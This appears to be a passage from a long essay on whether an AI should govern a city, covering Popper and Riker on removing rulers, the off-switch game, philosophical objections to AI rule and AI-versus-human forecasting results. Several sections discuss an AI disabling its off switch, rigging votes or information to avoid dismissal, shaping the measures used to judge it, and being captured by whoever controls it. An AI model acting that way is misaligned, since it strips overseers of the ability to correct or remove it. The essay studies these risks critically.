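### Popper and Riker on dismissing rulers

The philosopher Karl Popper based his theory of democracy on people's power to remove their rulers. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) traces the question "Who should rule?" back to Plato, whose answer was the best person, alone if possible. Expert rule gives the same answer. Popper wanted to replace the question with a practical one, how to constitute a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He did not claim that a majority vote to dismiss a government is always, or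 even usually, right.

In *On the Theory of Democracy*, an essay in Der Spiegel (1987), Popper went further and wrote that it doesn't matter who rules if people can remove the government peacefully. That seems too strong. An AI that is right 95 percent of the time governs better than a council that is right 75 percent of the time, even if voters can dismiss either one. The removal model supports a weaker claim, that a ruler's competence is little guide to what happens after the ruler fails.

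Popper also gave a reason why voters might judge a ruler well even if they could not have chosen the right policy. He quoted Pericles, who held that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone can judge it. People who have lived under a government have felt the effects of its policies. On this view, voters need to recognize bad results, which is easier than predicting them. That holds only if the results appear in time, and a badly designed flood barrier, for example, could stand for decades before a storm tests it.

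William Riker, an American political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from the mathematics of voting in his 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*. According to *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, the Cato Institute's review of the book, he argued that an election can't reveal a will of the people, because different voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences and politicians can manipulate any method. Riker concluded that voting only gives people "a way to get rid of rulers", and called it an "intermittent and sometimes random popular veto".

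Elections give politicians a reason to govern well as long as bad ones are more likely to lose office than good ones. Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, objects that Riker's version of democracy reduces to the random removal of officials, which may seem to be of little use. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, replies that Riker called election results arbitrary because they needn't reflect voters' sincere preferences, which doesn't make them random.

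The removal model suggests another reply to Mackie. If the city dismissed its AI in a randomly chosen fifth of years, regardless of its record, and every replacement were sound at first, the city could expect 2.2 bad years in 50 instead of 11. Random dismissal gives a ruler no incentive to rule well, but it prevents a failed ruler from staying for decades. Fixed terms of office have the same effect.

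Riker's paradoxes do make it harder to tell from a ruler's unpopularity whether it has failed. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, describes citizens who must choose between escalating a war, ending it and continuing as before. Three groups rank these options in different orders, and any two groups form a majority. Whatever the government does, some majority would prefer another option. Residents could be split in the same way over building a barrier, moving the endangered district and doing nothing. A majority would then disagree with a sound AI whatever it decided, so a vote to dismiss it would be weak evidence that it had failed. Ingham concludes that the paradoxes are a greater problem for Riker's own limited democracy, in which citizens do little except vote in elections, than for direct democracy.

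Popper also argued in the Der Spiegel essay that a government that voters can throw out has a strong incentive to keep them content. Whether an AI would respond to that incentive depends on its objective. An AI with a strong reason to stay in office might govern well to avoid dismissal, or it might make dismissal impossible.

### Whether an AI would let people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that has a plan and knows that a person may want to stop it. The robot can carry out the plan at once without consulting her, or announce the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot aims only to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain how good the plan is for her.

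Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 10 percent chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. If the person always recognizes which case she is in, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 9, because she allows the good plan and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

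The result changes when people make mistakes. If the person in this example chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 14e, and the robot should wait only if e is below about 36 percent. If the robot puts only a 1 percent probability on the plan being bad, that limit falls to about 5 percent. Both limits come from the same inequality as the veto model, except that q is the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong.

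Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about the plan's value follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best exactly when

σ² × R > |μ| × C

Here R measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the plan rises with the plan's value, averaged over what the robot believes. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The case for waiting rather than acting is stronger when the robot is less certain and the person has better judgment. If her choices have nothing to do with the plan's value, R is zero and waiting has no advantage.

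Their example of a case against waiting is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is far better than the toddler at choosing what to do, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Someone who favors AI rule could argue that voters would be much like the toddler when compared with a far more capable AI, and that their power to switch it off would mostly interrupt good government.

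That argument is persuasive only if the AI's confidence is reliable. The AI uses its own estimate of q, and it may be overconfident. An AI that is wrongly certain sees no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. The city should therefore base the veto on its own estimate of q, and not give the AI the final say on whether voters are fit to stop it.

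In simulations of the off-switch game, making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer to the person but, past a certain point, reduced the value it produced. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send the robot a message and finds that she has no incentive to lie.

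All these versions assume that the robot is trying to serve the person. If an intruder has turned an AI to some other purpose, no amount of uncertainty about the person's wishes would make it wait for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limitation: in the model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information about the plan. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

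### Conditions for a veto or removal to work

People can't use either power against a failure they don't notice. They will soon see errors if an AI begins to misjudge river levels, but they may not if it begins to undervalue the poorest district, because the right weight for that district is an unscored question. For failures of the second kind, d and the yearly chance of removal could both be close to zero.

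People must also still be able to use the power of removal after the AI fails. Suppose that one failure in ten puts the AI beyond removal, perhaps because it controls the vote count or the information that voters see, and that after the other nine people have the usual 50 percent chance of removing it each year. The expected number of bad years in 50 then rises from about one to about 2.1. More than half of those years come from the rare failures that put the AI beyond removal, which a faster removal process would not shorten.

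Removing the AI also requires something to replace it. Popper observed that voters often keep a bad government because they expect no alternative to be better, so he wanted a strong opposition. A city that dismissed its engineers when the AI took over would have nobody to replace it. The AI would be a single point of failure, meaning that if it failed, the whole system would fail because nothing independent could take over.

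A replacement can also be worse than the ruler it follows. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* considers the case where voters remove the people who believe in democracy. A city could likewise vote out an AI that accepted dismissal and install one that didn't. Letting the AI choose its own successor carries a different risk. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time when the power to appoint is more centralized. A highly capable decision-maker at the center greatly improves the appointments, but a failed AI there could pass its faults on to its successor.

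Finally, removal helps only with harm that continues or that people can reverse. An AI with a 1 percent yearly chance of failing has about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in 50 years, whether or not people can dismiss it afterwards. Prompt dismissal avoids most of the damage when the failure is bad government that would otherwise continue for years. But if the AI opens the floodgates during a storm, the flood does its damage before anyone can vote to dismiss the AI, and only a timely veto could have prevented it.

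## Philosophical arguments for and against rule by AI

In the models of a human veto and of removal, only the results of a government's decisions matter. If that is right, an AI that decided better than people and hardly ever failed ought to govern. Many philosophers reject that conclusion. Some doubt that an AI could make better political decisions than people, while others hold that even a ruler who never made a mistake could lack the right to rule.

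### The argument from better outcomes

The simplest argument for AI rule has three premises:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. An AI would make the better decision more often than any person or group of people.
3. Whoever would decide best ought to decide.

It follows that the AI should decide. People who think political questions have no correct answers will reject the first premise, and the second depends on evidence about real systems. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the third premise.

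People accept something like the third premise outside politics. Bentham's Bulldog observes that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, argues in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that citizens have a right to be governed competently by whoever holds power over them. On that view, residents of the district that floods most often could complain that voters who know nothing about rivers decide whether their homes flood. Brennan would satisfy the right by restricting the vote to competent citizens, but an AI more competent than any of them would seem to satisfy it better.

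In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund considers rule by wise people rather than by an AI. He grants the first two premises for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion follows, because someone can know best what ought to happen without having any right to make others do it. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon who knows that an operation would help, for example, still needs the patient's consent. But a vote, unlike a refusal of surgery, helps decide what happens to other people, so the objection needs a further reason why voters may reject a better decision-maker.

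### A case against democracy that stops short of AI rule

In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović argues for replacing democracy, but he doesn't want an AI to rule. He argues that good political decisions require a background in history, statistics, natural science, economics and other hard subjects, and that most people know too little about any of them. He thinks more schooling won't solve this, because politics requires understanding as well as facts. He adds that elections work badly in practice, since a powerful few shape public opinion and politicians who want to keep their jobs can't tell voters uncomfortable truths.

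He also argues that unequal political roles don't imply unequal worth. Countries already deny the vote to children and foreigners, whose happiness matters as much as anyone's. He concludes that a mixed constitution should replace democracy. Voters would decide some matters, bodies of the most able people would decide others, and perhaps randomly selected bodies would decide still others. AI could help with the transition, for example through games that simulate differently constituted parliaments.

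Arandjelović rejects letting a non-sentient AI make legislative decisions, arguing that politics involves value judgments that nobody can formalize, even in principle. He notes that people's beliefs are inconsistent and cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a proof that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

This is a weak reason to exclude AI. Language models learn from examples of human judgment, so nobody has to write the values down as formulas, and human legislators don't work from formulas either. Arrow's theorem limits any method of combining rankings, including a vote among able people. Without the exclusion, his argument from competence would favor an AI over human experts as soon as the AI understood the subjects better. An AI ruler would still have to meet his two other requirements, that a government's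 legitimacy come from the people and that they keep a legal way to suspend the government, such as a referendum that members of the public can start.

### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, for three reasons. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers build them with moral aims, while evolution had no moral aims. They could be more intelligent, which would help with problems such as dividing up resources in space. And they could be faster, which will matter if technology changes so quickly that people have no time to decide how to respond to some threats.

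These are claims about what AIs could become, and the essay lists six conditions that they should meet first:

- Strong evidence shows that they aren't secretly pursuing other aims.
- They are good at moral philosophy, want to find the truth and sometimes hold moral views that people don't.
- They remain willing to revise their values.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which the essay says isn't true of current AIs.
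- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and immensely superior to people before they take over most of them.
- They have made good decisions when less was at stake, for example in running a company.

Under these conditions, the argument is hard to dispute but also hard to apply. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked how anyone could trust the moral reasoning of an AI that has no body and doesn't face extinction. The blogger replied that the claim holds only if there are guarantees. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether AIs are better than the best humans at philosophy. But it also says that philosophers who have spent their lives on population ethics still disagree, and that the ideal world under one leading theory might have about 1 percent of the possible value under another. Philosophers can judge how well an AI argues, but any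 test of its conclusions has to work without agreed answers.

The first two conditions are also in tension. If an AI reaches a moral view that nearly everyone rejects, observers can't easily tell whether it has learned something or gone wrong.

The essay rejects the compromise of keeping a human veto. If an AI decides better than people do, it will usually be right when they disagree, so a veto would do harm, as would an amateur's veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. This agrees with the theorem that the better of two voters should settle every disagreement, but it leaves out the veto's value as insurance. Carlsen's results prove that he is the better player, and nobody fears that someone has tampered with him. If an AI's failures could be catastrophic, even an unreliable human veto can be worth keeping, so evidence for the first condition would have to rule out very rare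 failures.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people would block the advice that matters most. Most people take little interest in wild animal suffering, for example, so they would probably ignore an AI that recommended drastic action to relieve it. The errors people have not corrected tend to be the ones they least want to correct. That is plausible, but people would also strongly oppose a badly mistaken recommendation, so the more often an AI's advice shocks them, the less anyone can tell from their reactions whether it is working properly.

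The essay has several replies to the worry that AI rule would disenfranchise humans. An AI that reasoned better about morality would notice if ruling over people were wrong. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs managed the rest of the universe. And if conscious digital minds come to outnumber humans enormously, continued human rule would leave nearly everyone without a say. The blogger estimates that AI rule would greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say.

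The estimate assumes that digital minds are possible, that they will be extremely numerous and that AIs would treat them better than humans would. A number that large would justify giving power to any ruler, human or AI, who promised to use it for the benefit of digital minds, so the argument depends on how reliable the promise is. The proposal about the solar system also depends on a promise, because humans who couldn't enforce the agreement would keep their territory only as long as the AIs allowed it.

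Another reader commenting at Forethought objected that states and companies can rewrite an AI, so whoever controlled a ruling AI could capture every institution at once. The blogger answered that an AI under such control wouldn't be virtuous. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait until it was handed power and then seize control of it. That reply seems right, because an AI's good character when it takes power doesn't protect it from later tampering. The reader added that the chance of capture approaches 100 percent over time. If the risk were a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of capture would pass 95 percent after about 300 years, though better security could reduce the yearly risk.

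As a safeguard, the essay proposes requiring leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan first. That would no longer be rule by a single AI, and it would help only if the systems failed for different reasons.

### Whether politics has problems that an AI can solve

The philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2024), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, challenges the premise that an AI could decide better than people. He argues that algorithms need well-defined problems, with a stated goal and a way to tell better solutions from worse ones, whereas in politics people disagree about what the problem is and what would count as solving it. He concludes that AI is unlikely ever to take over political reasoning, and that people are at their best when making this kind of decision.

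A city could use an algorithm to find which flood barrier would prevent the most damage for a given cost. But some residents may think the real problem is a lack of affordable housing on higher ground, while others may think it is the city's long neglect of one district, and each problem would need a different remedy.

The article first appeared online in February 2023, and more capable AI has since weakened its first premise. Language models can take a vague question, suggest several ways to define it and argue for one. An AI could tell the council that its flood problem is really a housing problem. A narrower version of the argument still holds when the residents disagree about values. No fact about the river then shows which description is right, so an AI that picks one is making a political choice, just as the council would be. Neither has a demonstrated claim to greater accuracy on this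 part of politics, so the argument doesn't support the claim that people are better at such decisions.

### Authority that every reasonable person could accept

Estlund's own argument would apply even to an AI that was wiser than everyone. He assumes that a government must be able to justify its authority in terms that nobody has a qualified ground to reject. He doesn't define exactly which grounds qualify. Wanting to be king is not a qualified ground for rejecting a government, but a ground can qualify even if it is mistaken. For example, someone can reasonably deny that the pope has special political wisdom, even if the pope does have it. So a government can't appeal to some citizens' superior wisdom to justify giving them more power.

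Aristotle objected to rule by the wisest person for a different reason. He thought she would decide better by working with others, as several top students together would beat the best of them on a test. Estlund points out that Aristotle allowed an exception for someone so superior that consulting others would only do harm. An AI wiser than all voters combined might fit that exception. Estlund's own objection applies however wise the ruler is, because it concerns what reasonable people can be expected to accept.

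The objection is weaker on questions where an AI's answers can be checked against outcomes, so the acceptability requirement leaves more room for AI authority on those questions. Suppose an AI had predicted the river's winter peak better than every hydrologist for 20 years. A resident who still denied that it was the better forecaster would be rejecting a public record, and her ground for objecting might not qualify. She would have a stronger case if she denied that the AI knew how to weigh her district's interests against those of future generations, because no record could prove her wrong.

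The requirement is disputed. Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* concedes that epistocracy seems to violate it, but holds that universal suffrage is more unjust because it subjects people to incompetent rule. If Brennan is right, failing the requirement is a reason against AI rule, but not a decisive one.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) takes up the same challenge by considering a right against asymmetrical subjection, under which nobody may have legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. People in a democracy still have power over one another, but that power is mutual. He then compares this right with the right against paternalism. Adults may override a child's choices because the child falls below some level of competence and would otherwise make serious mistakes. Perhaps a large enough gap in competence could justify unequal political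 power in the same way.

If so, an AI's superiority would not be enough. Being better at managing a competent adult's affairs doesn't entitle anyone to take them over, so voters would also have to fall below some threshold of competence. But votes affect other people, so voters have a weaker claim to be left alone than people running their own lives. Estlund doesn't say where the threshold lies. He thinks defenders of democracy have to answer the challenge, and doesn't suggest that they can't.

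### Whether a machine could have hidden biases

John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated citizens extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people to govern well, but denies that educated people must therefore govern better, because as a group they may have other traits that damage their judgment. For example, if the people who sought education were more racist than average even after receiving it, their racism could cancel the benefit. He doesn't have to prove this, only show that a reasonable person could suspect it. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* describes this as one version of the demographic objection. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* replies that some forms of epistocracy escape the objection, and that it relies on questionable empirical assumptions when applied to the others.

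The objection applies to the claim that a particular system is more accurate, but not to an AI that is more accurate by definition, because the definition already takes its biases into account. An AI that forecasts floods very well may have used the records of officials who always protected wealthy districts first to learn how to rank districts. Rost cites an investigation that found substantial racial disparities in the predictions of COMPAS, an algorithm that estimates whether defendants will reoffend.

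An AI is easier to test for bias than a group of voters. The city could give it thousands of pairs of cases that differed only in the name of the district, see whether its decisions changed, and retrain it if they did. But such tests find only the biases someone thinks to look for. If residents disagree about how much protection a district deserves, they will also disagree about whether the AI is biased against it. A sole ruler's bias also pushes every decision the same way, whereas voters with different biases may partly offset one another.

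### Participation and understanding

In his 2016 article on algocracy, Danaher modeled his argument on Estlund's. He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it. He argues that complex algorithms reduce both, so they threaten legitimacy even when they produce good results.

He considers two responses and doubts that either can succeed without sacrificing other things people value. One is resistance, which means keeping algorithms out of public decisions. If an algorithm would place flood defenses where they saved more lives, a city that refused to use it would be accepting extra deaths for the sake of participation. The other is accommodation, which means using the algorithms but giving people a real role, such as reviewing the results. But reviewers who can't follow the algorithm's reasoning may do little more than approve its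 results.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that a legitimate authority holds power conditionally, but that if people believe an AI is superintelligent, nobody will feel qualified to resist it and people will defer to it blindly. The paper also warns that people's self-respect depends partly on seeing themselves as a source of valid claims. It therefore proposes using AI to help a society understand its own views, without making the results binding.

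Requiring everyone to understand public decisions may be too demanding. Few citizens could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and most don't consider the rates illegitimate for that reason. Defenders of AI rule could argue that people need only see that the system works. With a central bank, though, some outsiders understand the decisions well enough to tell everyone else when something is wrong.

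### Rulers whose reasons people cannot follow

Rost argues that theories of government have always taken such outsiders for granted. These theories assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. To see what happens without it, he imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution. The AI has power only over specific tasks, such as monitoring existential risks, and other levels of government keep the rest of their powers. People can formally suspend the AI and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job.

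He then applies six conditions and treats each of them as necessary.

| Condition | Problem with a far more capable AI | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess its reasons | None in existing theory |
| Non-domination | People can't effectively contest its decisions | None in existing theory |
| Subsidiarity, or deciding matters at the lowest level that can handle them | Its success draws more and more decisions upward | Enforceable limits on its mandate |
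| Resilience | It is a single point of failure | Several AIs that check one another |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations | Better tools for interpreting AI systems |
| Corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown | It may be able to resist | Technical safeguards that nobody has yet demonstrated |

Rost calls the first four failures structural because they persist no matter how people build the AI. He thinks that better institutions might repair subsidiarity and resilience, but that legitimacy and non-domination require new theory.

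The legitimacy condition draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires governments to justify their power by reasons that all citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail to meet this requirement. Its reasoning may be opaque because nobody has the tools to read it yet, which engineers might fix. Or it may be incomprehensible, so that people couldn't follow it even with full access, unlike a 200-page court opinion, which a diligent citizen can follow with effort.

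People might judge the AI by its record instead, which Rost considers the most promising route to legitimacy. But he worries that a sufficiently capable AI could shape the measures people use to judge it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those measures still captured what people cared about.

He finds a similar problem with accountability. Legislators can hold even a secretive central bank accountable because they can see for themselves whether inflation is under control and can replace the bank's leaders. If an AI were far more capable than its overseers, their powers to inspect, question and punish it would all depend on their ability to evaluate it. All three powers would therefore weaken together, much as voters with correlated errors tend to be wrong together.

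Rost recognizes that conditions taken from democratic theory might rule out such an AI by definition. He replies that the conditions give mixed results for existing institutions, which suggests that they aren't rigged, though it doesn't prove that they suit a nonhuman ruler. His verdict is also stricter than his examples support, because he treats failure on one condition as enough to reject an arrangement but admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six.

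The assumption that people couldn't follow the AI's reasons is also questionable, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. An AI might discover that a cheaper barrier upstream would protect more homes, and prove it with calculations that any engineer could verify. But the most capable AIs, for which the argument from better outcomes is strongest, are also the most likely to reason in ways that people can't check.

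### Domination by a benevolent ruler

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. On his account, one party dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other doesn't control that power, even if it never interferes. Even a perfectly benevolent AI would therefore dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

The usual remedy for domination by an institution is to reform it, for example by restricting its mandate or replacing its officials. Rost argues that this can't work when the source of domination is the gap in capability itself. That conclusion seems hasty, because a highly capable AI could still be under human control. An AI that people could reliably switch off would dominate them less than a mediocre general with a loyal army. The difficulty is making sure people can still switch it off as it becomes more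 capable.

A commenter at Forethought doubted that people would lose much under AI rule, because most have no real influence over large political questions now and might live more freely under a benevolent AI emperor. Estlund's account of symmetrical subjection helps identify the loss. In a democracy, each person is subject to everyone else but has an equal share in the same power. Under AI rule, people would still be equal to one another, but all would be subject to something none of them controlled.

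If the AI isn't a person, its rule may not violate a right that concerns power between people. But it would in effect violate that right if somebody could secretly direct or rewrite the AI, because that person would have power over others who had no such power in return.

### A people's moral achievements

Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI rule. Some objections to human epistocrats are indeed weaker against an AI ruler, because making an AI the ruler places no citizen above another, and an AI needn't share the interests of any class. Donahue then offers a new objection, that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

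A city that votes to tax itself for a barrier to protect its poorest district has done something admirable. If an AI orders the same barrier, the district is just as safe, but the residents can't take the same credit. This objection to rule by AI would hold even if the AI never made a mistake.

Donahue's argument assumes that a people can achieve something as a group. Estlund doubts that a people is a single agent with its own right to govern itself, and adds that even if it were, its self-government wouldn't make its individual members self-governing. But Donahue's argument may not require a people to be such an agent, since an orchestra can give a great performance without having a mind or rights of its own.

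A more serious problem with the objection is that people can't earn credit for good decisions unless they can also make bad ones, which harm others. A family whose home floods after a selfish vote has little reason to value the chance voters had to be generous. The objection also leaves room for a division of labor, in which an AI sets the height of the barriers and people decide which districts to protect first. It is a reason to leave some important moral decisions to voters, even if those decisions are somewhat less accurate, but it doesn't rule out AI authority over everything else.

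### Which objections a perfectly accurate AI would answer

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes instrumental reasons against epistocratic approaches, which depend on the consequences of those approaches, from non-instrumental reasons, which do not. The objections about incompetence and hidden bias would not apply to an AI that always made the right decision, on questions of value as well as fact. Innerarity's objection would also fail, because such an AI could exist only if political questions had right answers. Worries about capture would remain unless the AI were certain to stay accurate.

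Estlund's acceptability requirement and the demand for public reason are harder to meet because they depend on what people can know. If nobody could confirm that the AI was perfectly accurate, reasonable people could still reject its claim to rule. Proof of its accuracy might satisfy Estlund's requirement, but it would not meet the demand for public reason, because people would still need reasons for particular decisions that they could assess for themselves.

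An AI that was perfectly accurate, and known by everyone to be so, would still face the objections about domination, unequal subjection, participation and collective achievement. People who find these objections convincing think votes have value beyond making decisions more accurate or protecting against failure. They still have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for that value. By keeping votes, they would give up little if the AI were only slightly better than the electorate, but far more if it would prevent wars or famines that voters would cause.

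Bentham's Bulldog suggests that a morally superior AI would recognize any valid objection to its own rule and act on it. If participation mattered enough, a perfectly accurate AI would hand decisions back to people. But if the AI could take those decisions away again whenever it judged best, people would govern themselves only with its permission, and by Pettit's standard it would still dominate them.

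## Controlled comparisons of AI alone, people alone and both together

No real AI is perfectly accurate, so even people who care only about good decisions need to know whether human votes would improve on a particular system's answers. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers can be scored, by comparing the AI alone, people alone and some combination of the two. Forecasting is the scored task closest to policy judgment, since a city choosing a flood barrier is partly predicting future floods.

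### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events such as elections and economic changes. ForecastBench, a continuing public test, compares their forecasts with those of AI systems. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

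On the forecasting test ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in October 2025 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still led on every kind of question in March 2026. By July, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test.

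The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15 percent. These results can't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions would also fail to show a difference. The institute considers them more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

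ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come automatically from series such as economic statistics and stock prices, and favor systems that can look up a lot of data. Market questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

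However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline, and notes that the superforecasters didn't work in teams. The company has a commercial interest, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its own extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

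It is also unclear whether the AI is working alone. On market questions, entrants receive the current market price, which is already a human crowd's forecast. Good Judgment reports a correlation of 0.994 between some models' forecasts and the prices they received, so those models did little more than copy. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares entrants with that price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026, 442 had done worse than the price. With so many entrants, some would beat the price by luck, and once Dominus allowed for this, none had beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

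### Metaculus and its Cup

Metaculus has compared AI bots and people on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. In four quarterly contests, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of its top human forecasters, called Pros, beat a team of the best bots. The bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 relative to the Pros, where zero is a tie, and only the −8.9 could plausibly be due to chance. The Pros were still ahead in February 2026, when Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the platform's wider community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

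An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth.

One Cup is limited evidence, because the ranking depends partly on luck and on how many questions an entrant answers. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants. But only 54 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the lower half. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls recent Cup placings "exhibition results", even though Preseen's system came third that spring. The Cup also ranks entrants individually, so an AI can win it without being more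 accurate than the combined forecast of a team of Pros.

### Which human crowd the AI has to beat

Most voters aren't superforecasters, so the comparison with ordinary people matters more when judging AI rule, and AI has a clearer lead over them. The general public's median forecast once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025, it had dropped to 22nd as AI systems overtook it.

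People do much better in a prediction market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a human market, even after adjusting for the market's ability to keep updating. The earlier *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* found that such a group could rival a human crowd. The results are compatible because the human crowds were different. The earlier study used non-expert volunteers who each made a forecast at one point in time, whereas people in a market trade repeatedly, react to one another and can lose money by being wrong.

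An election is more like the volunteers' tournament than the market, because most voters answer once, on the same day, and gain nothing personally from being accurate. So the evidence that AI forecasts better than the public is relevant to elections, but the market results suggest that a city could also get better forecasts by changing how it consults people.

The best specialized systems may now also be able to find errors in market prices. Hindustan Times reports that the AI company FutureSearch had made 6 percent since June on a $100,000 portfolio of bets in which its AI disagreed with the market. This suggests some skill, but a few months of profit can be luck, and successful bettors are more likely to make the news.

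### When a person sees the AI's answer and then decides

An AI's output can be combined with human judgment in two main ways. A person can see the AI's answer and then decide, or people and the AI can answer separately and a formula can combine their answers. The two methods have produced very different results.

Most experiments have used the first method. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores.

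| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped people, but when the AI decided better than people did, they usually made its answers worse. The average loss was slightly larger, at −0.27, on tasks that required a choice from a fixed set of options, as most votes do.

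Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When classifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

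These experiments predate today's models, but a stronger model didn't remove the problem in medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. The median score on a standard rubric for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. The physicians who had it could therefore have done much better by relying on the model more.

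Forecasters gained more from AI advice. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 991 participants an assistant prompted to forecast well and others one prompted to be overconfident. Both groups were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a control group, which used a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts. The experiment shows that AI advice can improve human forecasts, but not whether people with an assistant forecast better than the AI alone.

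### Whether people can learn when to trust the AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the pooled experiments gave people little chance to learn. They reanalyzed the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no such feedback.

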